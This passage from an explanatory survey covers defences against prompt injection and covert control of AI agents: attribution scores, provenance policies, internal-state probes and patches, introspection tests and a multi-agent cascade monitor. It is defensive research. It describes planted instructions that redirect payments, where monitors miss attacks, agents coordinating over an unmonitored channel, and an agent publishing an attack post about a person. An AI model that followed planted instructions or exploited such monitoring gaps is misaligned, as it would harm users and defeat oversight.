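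The researchers scored each version with a reconstruction of CausalArmor's measure, which compares how much the user's request and the outside text each support an action. A lower score is a stronger sign of an attack. They calculated the scores with two open models, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 12B, and also scored unauthorised versions of the actions, such as a payment to Mallory.

| | Llama | Gemma |
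|---|---|---|
| Cases that looked more like an attack when a tool supplied the value | 24 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Average change in score from that harmless move | −1.18 | −1.01 |
| Average difference between an unauthorised action and the authorised one that used a tool | −0.53 | −0.46 |
| Unauthorised actions caught at a threshold that flags no authorised ones | 12 of 48 | 18 of 48 |

The direction of the harmless shift follows almost directly from the formula. Without the tool's result, the model would have to guess the account number, so the formula attributes much of the payment to that result. The size of the shift is more informative, because moving a value from the user to a tool changed the score more on average than removing the authorisation did, although with Gemma this held in only 14 of the 24 cases. At a threshold of zero, where the user's support equals that of the outside text,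 the Llama score flagged 30 of 48 authorised actions and 36 of 48 unauthorised ones.

The score still contains some information about attacks, and it should work better when users specify everything. Ahad and colleagues compared each unauthorised action with an authorised one that already relied on a tool. Compared with an action the user had specified completely, the unauthorised action would have scored lower by roughly the sum of the two shifts, or about 1.7 with Llama. But users often leave details to the agent. In a sample of 25 harmless benchmark tasks, the user's request had more support than the outside text in 75% of decisions where the user had supplied the value, and in 17% of those where the agent had to find it. The sample was small, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 16 to 94 percentage points.

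The 24 cases show how the score behaves, but they don't measure how often the problem arises in practice. The researchers constructed them so that a value could change source, and wrote the unauthorised actions themselves instead of waiting for a model to propose them. They also rebuilt CausalArmor's measure from its published description because its code was unavailable. They checked that the reconstruction behaved broadly as the published results suggest, but it may differ from the original in ways that affect the scores.

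### From a score to a blocked action

*AgentWatcher* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2026) adds explicit rules to a measure of influence. It first uses a language model's attention weights, which determine how strongly the model draws on each earlier piece of text, to find the passages that most influenced an action. A second model then reads those passages alongside the user's task and a list of rules, one of which exempts harmless instructions that the task requires. In the paper's own tests on AgentDojo, this method reduced successful attacks from 22% to 1% or less, while the share of harmless tasks completed fell only from 73% to 71%.

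Ahad and colleagues found that AgentWatcher distinguished authorised from unauthorised actions fairly well when the outside text agreed with the user, flagging 4 of the 24 authorised actions and 21 of the 24 unauthorised ones. When the outside text contained an instruction conflicting with the user's, AgentWatcher flagged all 24 actions of each kind.

AgentWatcher was arguably right to flag all of these, because its task is to detect injected instructions and the text contained one. But in half of them the agent was about to do what the user had asked, and a flag cancels the pending action. An attacker might therefore be able to stop an agent from working by planting an instruction it would have ignored, though the audit did not test this. In a separate comparison on 200 inputs, turning AgentWatcher on reduced successful attacks from 16% to 0% and completed tasks from 60% to 28%.

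AttriGuard (He et al.), which repeats a decision with weakened outside text, comes closer to testing for authority. It defines a tool call as suspicious if the call needs more influence from outside text than the user's task warrants. In practice, a call passes automatically if the repeated decision reproduces it exactly. If not, a language model usually reviews it. Ahad and colleagues ran each of the 24 cases ten times with the authorised action and ten times with the unauthorised one.

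| | Authorised actions | Unauthorised actions |
|---|---|---|
| Passed automatically | 70 of 240 (29.2%) | 138 of 240 (57.5%) |
| Went to review | 169 of 240 (70.4%) | 101 of 240 (42.1%) |
| Blocked at review | 112 of 169 (66.3%) | 86 of 101 (85.1%) |
| Blocked overall | 113 of 240 (47.1%) | 87 of 240 (36.3%) |

The review was stricter with unauthorised actions, but fewer of them reached it. Overall, AttriGuard blocked unauthorised actions 10.8 percentage points less often than authorised ones. The 95% confidence interval runs from 36.3 points less often to 14.6 points more often, so the test does not establish which kind AttriGuard blocks more often. It also does not explain why the repeated decision reproduced so many unauthorised calls.

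AttriGuard did much better in a live test, where agents chose their own actions and continued after a block. The test covered 14 tasks, each run five times in each of six conditions, giving 70 runs per condition. When outside text conflicted with the user's request, the unauthorised outcome occurred in 17 runs (24.3%) without AttriGuard and 2 (2.9%) with it. The authorised outcome rose from 38 runs to 47, but that increase could be due to chance. When there was no conflict, authorised outcomes were less common with AttriGuard, at 35 runs instead of 41 with no added text and 52 instead of 60 when the added text agreed with the user.

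The agent's behaviour after a block helps explain the difference between the two tests. When there was a conflicting instruction, AttriGuard blocked 13 unauthorised proposals, and in 12 of those runs the agent then did what the user wanted. It also blocked nine proposals that matched the user's request, and the authorised outcome was lost in all nine cases. The researchers also found a fault in the version they tested, which let some calls through unchecked after a block. Two of these calls produced the unauthorised outcome, so the fault may account for both remaining failures. With only 14 tasks and one fixed conflicting instruction, the live test provides little evidence about an attacker who adapts to the defence.

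### Recording permissions and provenance

Instead of estimating what influenced an action, an agent's software can record where each value came from (its provenance) and check whether that source may supply it. The best-known system of this kind is CaMeL, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025. Following the description by Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, it would handle the payment to Alice like this:

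1. A planning model reads the user's request, but no outside text, and writes a short program that looks up Alice's account number and sends her £50.
2. Ordinary software runs the program. If the number is buried in an email, a separate model with no access to tools extracts it.
3. The software labels each value with its sources and with who may read it.
4. Before each tool call, a policy checks the labels and allows or refuses the call.

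An email containing an instruction to pay Mallory cannot add a step to the program, because the planning model never receives the email. It can only change a value, such as the extracted account number, and the policy is meant to catch such changes.

Provenance tracking still requires someone to decide in advance which sources may supply which details. One of Nikolaou and colleagues' sample rules blocks any payment whose recipient or amount comes from an untrusted source. This would stop the payment to Mallory, but also the one to Alice if the banking tool's results counted as untrusted.

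Later systems make those decisions more precise. *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to summarise a website and email the summary to their boss. The website should determine the body of the email but not its recipient. The paper's system, PACT, therefore sets a separate trust requirement for each part of a tool call. On the three strongest models tested, PACT stopped every attack and completed 38% to 46% of harmless tasks, compared with 29% to 31% for CaMeL. However, the test had only 27 attacks, and at least 24 of them failed even without a defence. PACT's automatic labelling correctly identified a value's source only 77% of the time on 20 real tools.

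*Aligning Provenance with Authorization* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) presents AuthGraph. Before the agent reads anything from outside, AuthGraph decides which tool should supply each value. In the paper's example, a hotel listing contains a fake flight code, which AuthGraph rejects because flight codes may come only from the flight search. By the same logic, it could accept Alice's account number from the bank's directory and reject one from an email. The table gives the paper's results with GPT-4o on AgentDojo and on AgentDyn, a benchmark of more open-ended tasks.

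| Defence | Successful attacks, AgentDojo | Harmless tasks completed, AgentDojo | Harmless tasks completed, AgentDyn | Running time, AgentDojo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 79% | 53% | 1× |
| CaMeL | 0% | 53% | 0% | 9.2× |
| AuthGraph | 1% | 76% | 51% | 1.9× |

These results contradict *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), which describes CaMeL's task performance as comparable to an undefended agent's. CaMeL writes its plan beforehand, so it has trouble when the next step depends on something the agent hasn't read yet. AuthGraph can revise its plan during a task, but it relies on language models for some of its checks and so gives up part of CaMeL's guarantee.

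*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) argues that such comparisons exaggerate the drawbacks. Many deployed agents ask a person to approve every consequential action, and provenance labels can make most of those requests unnecessary. With OpenAI's o3-mini, an agent that asked for approval of every consequential action could complete 24% of AgentDojo tasks without any human approval. FIDES, which labels data as trusted or untrusted and secret or public, raised this to 50%, and Prudentia, the system the paper introduces, raised it to 59%.

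Prudentia can also ask the user to endorse a whole document. If an email contains a to-do list with ten items, one endorsement replaces ten separate approvals, but a user who misses an eleventh item planted in the email would authorise that too. AuthGraph has a similar limit when a user tells it to follow all the instructions in an email, because this gives the email's author authority over the task.

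Correct labels don't stop every attack. Wang, Zou and colleagues point out that an attacker could leave an email's recipient unchanged and put a phishing advertisement in the body, where outside text is allowed. *DelegateGuard* (2026) proves that if a recipient is authorised but outsiders can observe what it receives, no monitor that ignores the content and quantity of messages can prevent leaks to that recipient.

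The limits a user places on a permission can also be lost as it passes between systems. In an example by Zhou and Zhang, a user allows an agent to send one summary to Alice, but the mail service receives only a general permission to send mail. If the agent addressed the summary to Bob instead, the service would correctly accept its credentials and deliver it. In another example, a user authorises one purchase, and the agent passes that permission to two helpers. Each helper stays within its own limit by buying one item, but together they exceed the user's limit.

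### An operator with authority who stays hidden

All these systems assume that someone has legitimate authority over the agent. Kolluri and colleagues assume that the user is trusted, and *AGATE* (2026) derives authority from what the operator has declared. This makes sense for protecting operators from attackers. But the public may need protection from the operator, who can be fully entitled to instruct an agent and still deceive people about who wrote its posts.

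A source can be hidden without lacking authority, and can lack authority without being hidden:

| | The observer can see the source | The observer cannot see the source |
|---|---|---|
| The source has authority | An operator publishes the instructions an agent follows | An operator dictates posts and presents them as the agent's own |
| The source has no authority | A stranger's public comment redirects an agent | A hidden line in an email redirects an agent |

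A permission check reveals little about a concealed operator, as the MJ Rathbun case shows. On 12 February, before the operator came forward, Willison (2026) described the agent as "autonomous enough" to answer the rejection of its code with a link to its blog post about Shambaugh. Suppose the operator had dictated that post, which falls under the possibility that Shambaugh put at 20%. CaMeL would have treated the text as trusted, and AgentWatcher would have had no injected instruction to find. CausalArmor would have found that the operator's request strongly supported the post, the pattern it associates with safe actions, so tighter control by the operator would have made the post look safer.

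Detecting the deception would require comparing the operator's public account with a private record. If provenance labels in a log marked the post's text as the operator's, they would contradict a claim that the agent wrote it. But the operator usually keeps that log and could alter it. The Shamblog notes that the Rathbun operator's statement and configuration file might be invented, so Shambaugh had to rely on smaller clues, such as the curly apostrophes in the operator's later post. The agent's post used straight ones, which suggests that someone had pasted the later post from a word processor.

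The operator had full authority over the agent but reports using it very little, with messages such as "respond how you want" and "you respond, dont ask me". If this account is true, the case is the reverse of the banking tool, which had a large influence and no authority. Statistical measures might find almost no influence from the operator's messages, even though the operator had set the agent's terms and kept it running for six days after the attack.

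It is harder to determine whether the operator authorised the attack than whether they ordered it. The agent's configuration file included "Don't stand down" and an instruction to push back against people who tried to intimidate it. It also included instructions not to be "an asshole" or leak private material, followed by "Everything else is fair game." The attack could count as following or breaking these instructions. The agent could also edit the file, and the operator didn't know when some of the lines were added. If the operator had required approval for each post, a reliable log would have shown whether they approved the attack or the agent published it without permission.

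## Looking for outside control in a model's internal activity

Replay and permission records don't show a language model's internal activity, but an investigator who has the model's weights can examine the numbers it computes while choosing an action. In tests, researchers could often tell from these numbers that a model had read a planted instruction, and changing the numbers stopped some attacks. But a method that works on one kind of attack often fails on another, and none of these methods detects an operator who instructs the agent in the usual way.

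### Decoding a signal and testing its effect

Neuroscientists distinguish between decoding a signal from the brain and showing that the signal drives behaviour. To decode a signal, they record brain activity and train a classifier to predict what an animal sees or is about to do. If the classifier succeeds, the activity contains that information, but the brain may not be using it. To find out, researchers stimulate, silence or damage the recorded area and check whether the behaviour changes.

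Experiments on monkeys that judge which way a cloud of dots is moving show that brain activity can predict a choice without being needed to make it. In 1990, Daniel Salzman, Kenneth Britten and William Newsome stimulated cells in a visual area called MT that respond to one direction of motion, and the monkeys' judgements shifted towards that direction. Activity in another area, LIP, also predicts the monkey's choice. But when Leor Katz and colleagues temporarily silenced LIP in 2016, the monkeys judged the dots about as well as before.

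Language models allow both kinds of experiment. For each token (fragment of text) it processes, a model keeps a list of numbers, its internal state, which each layer updates in turn. Researchers can decode this state with a probe, a simple classifier, often just a weighted sum of the numbers, trained to recognise something such as a planted instruction. Activation patching corresponds to stimulation because it changes the state during a run, often by copying in part of the state from another run. Replay changes only the text the model receives. Patches also need careful interpretation, as the "*Donkey Kong* transistors" in the microprocessor study showed.

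### Detecting a drift of task

An early probe for planted instructions came from Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2024), in *Get my drift?*. They wanted to detect task drift, a departure from the user's request caused by outside text. Their method has four steps:

1. Give the model the user's request alone and record its state at the last token.
2. Add the outside document and record the state again.
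3. Subtract the first state from the second.
4. Use a linear classifier to decide whether the difference looks like the effect of a clean document or of one containing an instruction.

The classifier was trained on harmless planted instructions, such as trivia questions, and tested on attacks that were not in its training data. Its performance was measured by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen poisoned document scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect classifier gives 1. The best classifiers scored at least 0.99 on all six models tested. On about 13,000 harder examples, which included long and multilingual documents, the score for one model fell to 0.934. Retraining on similar examples raised it to 0.989.

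A second version measured how far the state had moved, and the distance was about the same whether or not the model carried out the planted instruction. The method therefore detects that a model has come across an instruction, which is enough reason to block a document but doesn't show that the instruction caused anything the agent did later.

In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) later studied why models follow such text. They trained probes to show which role, such as user or tool, a model assigns to a piece of text. Models assigned text that sounded like the user's to the user, even when it was labeled as coming from a tool, and the degree of confusion predicted whether the attack would succeed. An investigator can use such a probe to see how the model classified the text, but the model may be wrong about who wrote it.

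### Role probes and patches in Qwen

Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Readable Before Actionable*, tested whether a probe can read if a command is an instruction or material to work on, and whether changing that signal changes what the model does. Their prompts used the same command in both roles. "Execute this request: Calculate 24 plus 76" asks for a calculation, while "Summarize this note: Calculate 24 plus 76" asks for a summary. Half of the 1,440 prompts put the command in quotation marks.

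In the strictest test, they reversed the relationship between quotation marks and role after training, so that a probe relying on the marks would fail. The probe still reached an AUROC of 0.924 on Qwen-2.5-7B, a small open model, and 0.918 on Llama-3.1-8B. A classifier that used only surface features such as length and punctuation scored 0.508. However, that classifier did not see the words, and "execute" and "summarize" are enough to identify the role. Both versions also came entirely from the user. The probe therefore distinguishes commands to carry out from commands to process, but does not identify who wrote them.

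Yu and colleagues then averaged the difference between the states for instructions and for data, and called the result the role direction. They used it to patch 100 pairs of prompts, in which one prompt called for a weather tool and the other for a calculator. Suppose a state had only two numbers, and the first was the role part. If the calculator prompt's state is (−2, 5) and the weather prompt's is (3, 1), patching the role part from the weather prompt into the calculator prompt gives (3, 5), and patching everything else gives (−2, 1). The table shows how often each patch switched Qwen's choice from the calculator to the weather tool.

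| Layer (of 28) | Whole state replaced | Role part replaced | Everything else replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 16 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 18 | 100% | 82% | 4% |
| 20 | 100% | 96% | 6% |
| 22 | 100% | 98% | 7% |

Probes could read the role at earlier layers, where the patches had almost no effect. Yu and colleagues call this a gap between readability and actionability. As with LIP, a signal can be easy to decode where changing it makes no difference.

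The late-layer result is harder to interpret. Both prompts in each pair were legitimate user requests, so they did not differ in role, yet exchanging the "role" part changed which tool came next. In late layers, that direction must therefore also carry information about the next tool, perhaps because the prompts that defined it differed in the action they called for (calculating or summarising) as well as in role. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the test measures sensitivity along the direction and does not isolate a difference in role. They also estimated the direction separately at each layer, so part of the gap could come from a change in what it represents.

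### Editing the state of a hijacked agent

Yu and colleagues also paired runs from AgentDojo, the benchmark of simulated assistants. In each pair, the agent followed a planted instruction in one run and resisted it in the other, on the same Slack task. Copying the state at layer 20 from a hijacked run into a resisted one raised the attack's success rate to 65.4%. The reverse swap lowered it to 15.2% in the hijacked runs. Control patches in the resisted runs, such as a random direction, gave success rates of 5.6% to 7.5%. These swaps transfer everything that differs between two runs, so they show where the state matters but not which part of it matters.

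A defender would not have a matching run to copy from. Yu and colleagues therefore tried an edit that needs only a direction:

new state = old state − λ × (excess over the harmless average) × direction

The excess is how far the state lies along the direction beyond its average on harmless prompts. If there is no excess, the edit does not change the state. In the main tests λ was 32, which makes the edit forceful. For example, if the harmless average is 2 and the current value is 3, the edit moves the value to −29.

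The choice of direction made a large difference, as these results show.

| Attacks and model | Direction used for the edit | Attacks that succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Slack, Qwen | Hijacked minus resisted Slack runs | 34.6% → 21.2% |
| Slack, Qwen | The same, leaving out the type of attack tested | 34.6% → 24.6% |
| Slack, Qwen | Role direction from the controlled prompts | 34.6% → 33.8% |
| Workspace, Qwen | Hijacked minus resisted Workspace runs | 31.2% → 18.8% |
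| Poisoned memory, Qwen | Trusted minus untrusted memory | 62.4% → 18.5% |
| Instructions encoded in base64, Qwen | Tool-output direction | 45.2% → 39.1% |
| Attacks adapted to the defence, Llama | Fixed direction | 26.3% → 27.4% |

The role direction that reliably switched tools in the controlled prompts did almost nothing on Slack. The edit that worked on Slack used a direction estimated from runs in which the attack had already succeeded or failed. That direction may therefore reflect only that the agent is about to do what the attacker wants, not where the idea came from. Directions also transferred poorly between sources. One learned from tool outputs cut attacks through tool outputs from 85.2% to 15.4%, but left attacks through Slack and memory near their original rates.

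The location of the edit also mattered. In a separate set of 96 runs, 84.4% of attacks succeeded without an edit. Editing the state just before the agent acted reduced this to 31.3%, and editing the planted text reduced it to 28.1%, but editing a random token barely changed it, at 83.3%. A single edit at layer 24 worked poorly in long runs. Among the 44 runs with at least three steps, 84.1% of attacks still succeeded, compared with 38.6% after the same edit at layer 20. Editing the whole tool output largely solved this problem, probably because a narrower edit leaves tokens from which the agent can pick up the planted text again.

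### Whether a probe works on a new attack

A probe trained on one form of misbehaviour can miss another completely. Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram (2026), in *The Agent Knew*, trained a probe to recognise when an agent was about to exceed its permissions. They used pairs of tasks that differed in one fact, such as a line of company policy, that determined whether an action was allowed. The probe had an AUROC of 0.94 just before the action.

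The same probe raised no alarms on AgentDojo, where the planted instructions were signed in the user's name and the agents treated them as the user's requests. Fayyazi and colleagues conclude that the probe detects whether the agent considers an action unauthorised, so it misses forgeries that convince the agent. After they refitted it on 29 AgentDojo tasks, it worked on 68 others. Using its alarms to decide when to edit the state reduced the rate of successful attacks on two models, from 11.7% to 5.7% on Gemma-4 and from 28.5% to 17.5% on gpt-oss, with little change in useful work.

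Refitting a probe requires examples of the new attack, and attacks change. In a ten-task test in *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026), none of the models followed *AgentDojo*'s standard attack, a message that claims to come from the user. The same models did act on a differently worded instruction in records such as a friend's payment or a bill. A probe fitted to the standard attack might have learned to recognise an attack that no longer works. Attackers can also try to evade the probe, and Fayyazi and colleagues did not test theirs against agents or attacks optimised to do so.

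Probes also don't always work better than reading what the agent writes. In *The Agent Knew*, once the agents had written out a plan, a language model that read it predicted violations about as well as the probe did. The probe's main advantage at that point was speed, at less than 20 microseconds per action. *The Window Is in the Reasoning* (2026) found that probes did better than text monitors during the first fifth of an agent's reasoning about a planted instruction, when the agent had written down less of its decision.

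### Whether a model can tell that its words came from elsewhere

An investigator could also ask the model whether it notices interference. Anthropic published experiments on this in 2025. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) describes how researchers obtained a pattern for a word such as "dust" by comparing the model's state when asked about dust with its average state for other words. They told the model that researchers could inject thoughts, added the pattern to its state, and asked whether it noticed anything.

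In about 20% of trials at the best layer and injection strength, Claude Opus 4.1 reported an injected thought before mentioning the injected word, then named it correctly. Anthropic's released models raised no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection, which is consistent with an actual false alarm rate of up to about 3%. If someone tampered with 100 of 10,000 runs, the model would detect 20 of them. With no false alarms, every report would be right, but at a 3% rate the model would also make 297 false reports, and only about 6% of all reports would be right.

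Some failures are especially relevant to hidden control. After an injection of "ocean", the model denied detecting it in an answer that the injection had visibly shaped: "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." When Lindsey asked whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the experiment, only 2 of 50 answers suggested that it had noticed the injection.

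In another experiment, the researchers showed the model a sentence, asked for the first word that came to mind, and filled in an unrelated answer for it, such as "bread". When asked whether it had meant to say that, the model usually called it an accident. If the researchers had also injected the pattern for "bread" into the model's internal state before the answer, it more often said it had meant the word and made up a reason for it. Injecting the pattern after the answer, or injecting the pattern for a different word, did not have this effect.

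This suggests the model compares its answer with what its earlier state would have led it to say. Such a check might expose text that someone typed into the agent's side of a conversation. It would be much less useful against prompt injection, because a planted instruction shapes the state before the agent acts. The action would match that earlier state, as "bread" did after the injection.

*Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested inserted text more widely. The researchers chose everyday questions that a model consistently answered the same way, such as whether it preferred indie games or blockbusters, and inserted text arguing for the other option. When asked, Claude Opus 4.5 recognised 9% to 35% of these insertions, depending on where they appeared, and never denied writing its own text. The strongest prompting raised detection of inserted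 reasoning to 95%.

Results on realistic records were much less reliable. When Wang and colleagues asked about transcripts of coding work, Claude Opus 4.6 labeled almost everything as not its own, including most of its own successful work. Opus 4.5 partly relied on hidden formatting tags that the testing software had added to another model's messages. Models asked only to continue an altered conversation almost never mentioned the alteration.

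Other groups have reproduced the injection results in open models but disagree about what they mean. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues) reports moderate detection with no false alarms, and attributes the ability largely to the training that turns a raw model into an assistant. *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) reports that a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model usually denied an injection even though its middle layers contained a clear sign of it. Giving the model a document arguing that AI introspection is possible raised detection from 0.3% to 39.9% and false alarms by only 0.6 percentage points.

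The sharpest criticism comes from *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026), which added trials that left the model's state alone but used a prompt to tell the model it was obsessed with a certain concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B, which had detected real injections, often reported injected thoughts in these trials too. They could not tell injections from prompts even when "manipulated by text" was a possible answer. Singh and colleagues argue that the models detect that something is odd, which doesn't require inspecting their own states.

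Pearson-Vogel and colleagues have some evidence that the model's response is more than a general alarm that something is odd. The model's guesses carried 1.05 bits of information about which of nine concepts they had injected. Perfect guesses would carry 3.17 bits if all nine were equally common. A general alarm could still help an investigator, but it would have to respond to text, since outsiders usually steer agents that way. Singh and colleagues' results also suggest that the model would often misreport the cause.

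### An operator who uses the ordinary channel

Probes and patches require access to the model's internal state, and only the provider has that access if the model is closed. The investigator also needs a probe that works on the attack in question and a known direction that represents "outside instruction". Yu and colleagues' results on Slack cast doubt on whether one such direction exists for all sources.

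Even with all of this, an investigator would not detect a covert operator who sends the agent ordinary instructions. Suppose the operator tells the agent to publish an attack on someone and then presents the post as the agent's own idea. A role probe would correctly classify the message as an instruction. Abdelnabi and colleagues' method measures drift from the user's request, which it assumes is legitimate, so an agent that obeyed the operator exactly would show no drift. Nothing would trigger Fayyazi and colleagues' probe if the agent took the post to be authorised. The agent would also have nothing unusual to report, because it normally follows its operator's instructions.

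Patching could measure how strongly the operator's message affected the post, but it would be a roundabout way to detect the operator's control. To reproduce the model's internal state, the investigator needs the text the model received, which already contains the operator's instruction in plain words. If the operator logged in and typed the post themselves, no model ran, so there is no internal state to examine.

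## Detecting agents that steer one another

An agent's hidden instructions can also come from another agent. In a group, an agent that has read a planted instruction can pass it on in a message, a shared file or tool output, and the others may treat it as ordinary work from a fellow agent. Researchers have built monitors that map influence across a whole group, and these catch most attacks in tests where they can read every channel. In July 2026, about 1,200 of OpenAI's test agents coordinated over a channel that had no monitor.

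### Four channels and one matrix

*CASPIAN*, published in May 2026, looks for cascades, in which a planted instruction or a mistake spreads from agent to agent and gathers strength on the way. It reads four kinds of log:

| Channel | What the log records | What the monitor extracts |
|---|---|---|
| Communication | Messages between agents | An embedding of the text, the sender and the receiver |
| Memory | Reading and writing of shared memory | An embedding of the content and the type of operation |
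| Tools | Tool calls and their results | The tool's name, its inputs and its output |
| Execution | How each agent ran | Amount of text processed, delays, errors and whether the agent finished |

The execution channel contains no text, but an agent that suddenly takes twice as long may be reacting to something. At each turn, the monitor works through these steps:

1. It converts each log entry into an event with a source agent, a target agent and a channel. A group message becomes a separate event for every agent that can read it.
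2. It discards events between agents that the system's design does not connect.
3. For each source, target and channel, it averages the turn's events into one list of numbers for the source and another for the target.
4. It predicts the target's numbers from a running average of that target's earlier ones, and keeps the part that this prediction misses.
5. It measures how closely the source's numbers are related to that leftover part. The result is the influence score.
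6. It puts the scores into a matrix with a row for each source and a column for each target, combining the four channels.

In the simplest case, the source and the target are each described by one number and the data are Gaussian. If their correlation is ρ after controlling for the target's history, the score is −½ ln(1 − ρ²). A correlation of 0.6 gives a score of 0.22 nats.

### The spectral test and the search for an origin

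CASPIAN summarises the matrix by its two largest singular values, λ₁ and λ₂, which measure the strength of the two strongest separate patterns in it. If one agent influences all the others and no other agent has any influence, a single pattern accounts for the whole matrix and λ₂ is zero. The monitor also calculates the gap, g = 1 − λ₂/λ₁.

An alert begins when λ₁ and λ₁ + λ₂ both rise and the relative gap g shrinks, all in the same turn. For example, if λ₁ and λ₂ go from 1 and 0.2 to 1.2 and 0.6, their sum rises from 1.2 to 1.8 and g falls from 0.8 to 0.5. The monitor confirms a cascade immediately if there is a strong enough route through the network and either the ratio λ₂/λ₁ has changed abruptly or the influence has spread over several channels. Otherwise it watches for 1/g turns, rounded up, which is two turns in this example. It then confirms the cascade if the alert conditions held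 for at least half of that time and either the abrupt ratio change or the spread occurred.

A shrinking gap can mean that the agents are becoming less tightly coupled, although the developers interpret it as a sign of tighter coupling. Suppose four agents form two pairs, with equal influence inside each pair and none between the pairs. The two patterns are equally strong, so the gap is 0. If all four agents influence one another equally, λ₂ is a third of λ₁ and the gap is 0.67. An instruction could spread to all four agents only in the second case, which has the larger gap.

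The printed formulas also have a problem. Before calculating the singular values, the monitor divides each score by the square root of the product of the source's total outgoing influence and the target's total incoming influence. If "total" means the sum of the scores, as it usually does, this fixes λ₁ at 1 whatever the agents do, apart from the effect of a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. λ₁ could not then have risen to 1.2, as it does in the example.

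Two of the confirmation tests also add nothing. The test for an abrupt change passes if the ratio's relative change exceeds its absolute change, which is always true when a ratio below 1 rises. The test for a strong route compares the best route's weakest link with a weighted average of all links. It always passes because the printed definition counts a single link as a route, and the strongest link can't be weaker than the average. Yet the paper reports that accuracy changes when these components are removed, so the software probably does something that isn't in the formulas.

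The monitor labels as the origin of a cascade the agent with the most outgoing influence during the turn when the alert began. It also identifies an "amplifier", which sends the most influence relative to what it receives, and a "bridge", which both receives and sends a lot. It then ranks the routes by the strength of their weakest link and lists the top three.

The origin in this sense is always an agent, so if a web page misled the first agent, the trace stops at that agent and the investigator still has to find out what it had read. An honest coordinator that assigns everyone's tasks would also have a lot of outgoing influence, so the monitor could easily flag it as the origin of a cascade that started elsewhere.

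### How well the monitor works

The developers tested CASPIAN on 727 scenarios from two benchmarks, each run on four frameworks for building groups of agents. About 23% of the scenarios contained no attack. The table compares some of the monitors on AutoGen and on LLM Debate, a framework in which agents debate to reach an answer.

| Monitor | What it examines | AUROC, AutoGen | Attacks caught on AutoGen with 5% false alarms | AUROC, LLM Debate |
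|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 2 | Single messages | 0.618 | 28% | 0.579 |
| Language-model judge | Ten turns at a time | 0.763 | 61% | 0.736 |
| Language-model judge | The whole run, afterwards | 0.811 | 71% | 0.765 |
| BlindGuard | The network of messages | 0.815 | 65% | 0.802 |
| GUARDIAN | The network of messages over time | 0.818 | 63% | 0.796 |
| CASPIAN | All four channels | 0.942 | 87% | 0.875 or 0.915 |

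The paper gives two figures for LLM Debate with the same language model, 0.915 in its comparison of monitors and 0.875 in its comparison of language models. The lower figure fits better with the breakdown by attack type, where none of LLM Debate's six scores exceeds 0.894. Both figures are well above the baselines.

On AutoGen, the monitor raised an alert within five turns of the attack in 79% of cases. It added less than 1% to the running time because it makes no extra calls to a language model. With a 5% false positive rate, however, only about 15% of its alarms would be correct if one run in 100 were attacked.

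Tracing attacks was harder than detecting them. Among attacks that had spread successfully, the monitor identified the correct origin in 73% to 86% of cases, depending on the benchmark and framework. It correctly identified the origin, amplifier and bridge together in 33% to 51%. Those results are useful for deciding which agent to inspect first, but they would be weak grounds for an accusation.

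Accuracy also depended on having all the logs. Averaged over every setting, the AUROC was 0.906 with all four channels, 0.883 without the execution channel and 0.806 with messages alone. The developers did not test attackers who knew about the monitor and tried to evade it.

### Whether the score is transfer entropy

The paper calls its score a form of conditional transfer entropy. Transfer entropy relates the target's next state to the source's past. CASPIAN instead calculates

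I(source this turn ; target this turn | running average of the target's past)

so it resembles transfer entropy without being an estimate of it. The most important difference is the timing. If a message arrives early in a turn and the target responds before the turn ends, the score may capture real influence. It will also pick up anything that affected both agents during that turn.

In the earlier case, a hidden operator who prompts agents A and B at the same moment can make A appear to influence B. The transfer entropy is zero in both directions, but if the operator tosses a coin each turn and each agent obeys nine times in ten, their actions within a turn share 0.32 bits of information. The monitor scores a pair only if the log contains an event from one to the other, but a routine status message from A to B would meet that requirement. The developers say that conditioning on the target's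 history reduces false links from shared prompts. This can help with prompts that persist from turn to turn, but not with a new prompt, because it is not yet in either agent's history.

The target's signal is also a problem. According to the paper's description, the monitor derives both the source's and the target's numbers from the same logged events. If both sets of numbers partly describe the same message, they may be related before the target has responded to it.

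The running average and the covariance calculation lose information too. An average keeps the general level of past behaviour but blurs its order, so the analysis may attribute to the source something that the target's exact history would have predicted. The covariance calculation detects only relationships in which one number tends to rise or fall with another, so it would miss the earlier example of two coins whose XOR determines the outcome.

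The monitor still detects attacks well, with an AUROC of 0.906, but a high score from A to B is weak evidence that A steered B. A version that used a fuller calculation of conditional transfer entropy had almost the same AUROC (0.908) but detected fewer attacks early. Leaving out the target's history lowered the AUROC to 0.797.

### Coordination without communication

A group can also behave in a coordinated way when its members exchange no messages. In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Riedl (2025) studied this with a guessing game. Ten agents each proposed a whole number, and the numbers had to add up to a hidden target. The agents could not see one another's guesses and did not know how many others were playing. After each round, they learned only whether the total was too high or too low. If all the agents respond in the same way, the total swings above and below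 the target, so the group does better when its members take different roles.

Riedl measured coordination by information decomposition, which divides what two agents' current guesses reveal about their next guesses into four parts:

I(A and B now ; A and B next) = unique to A + unique to B + redundant + synergistic

The redundant part is available from either agent alone, and the synergistic part only from both together, as with the two coins. Another test compares the group with its members. If V is the group's error (the total minus the target), the score is

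S = I(V now ; V next) − the sum over all agents of I(agent's guess now ; V next)

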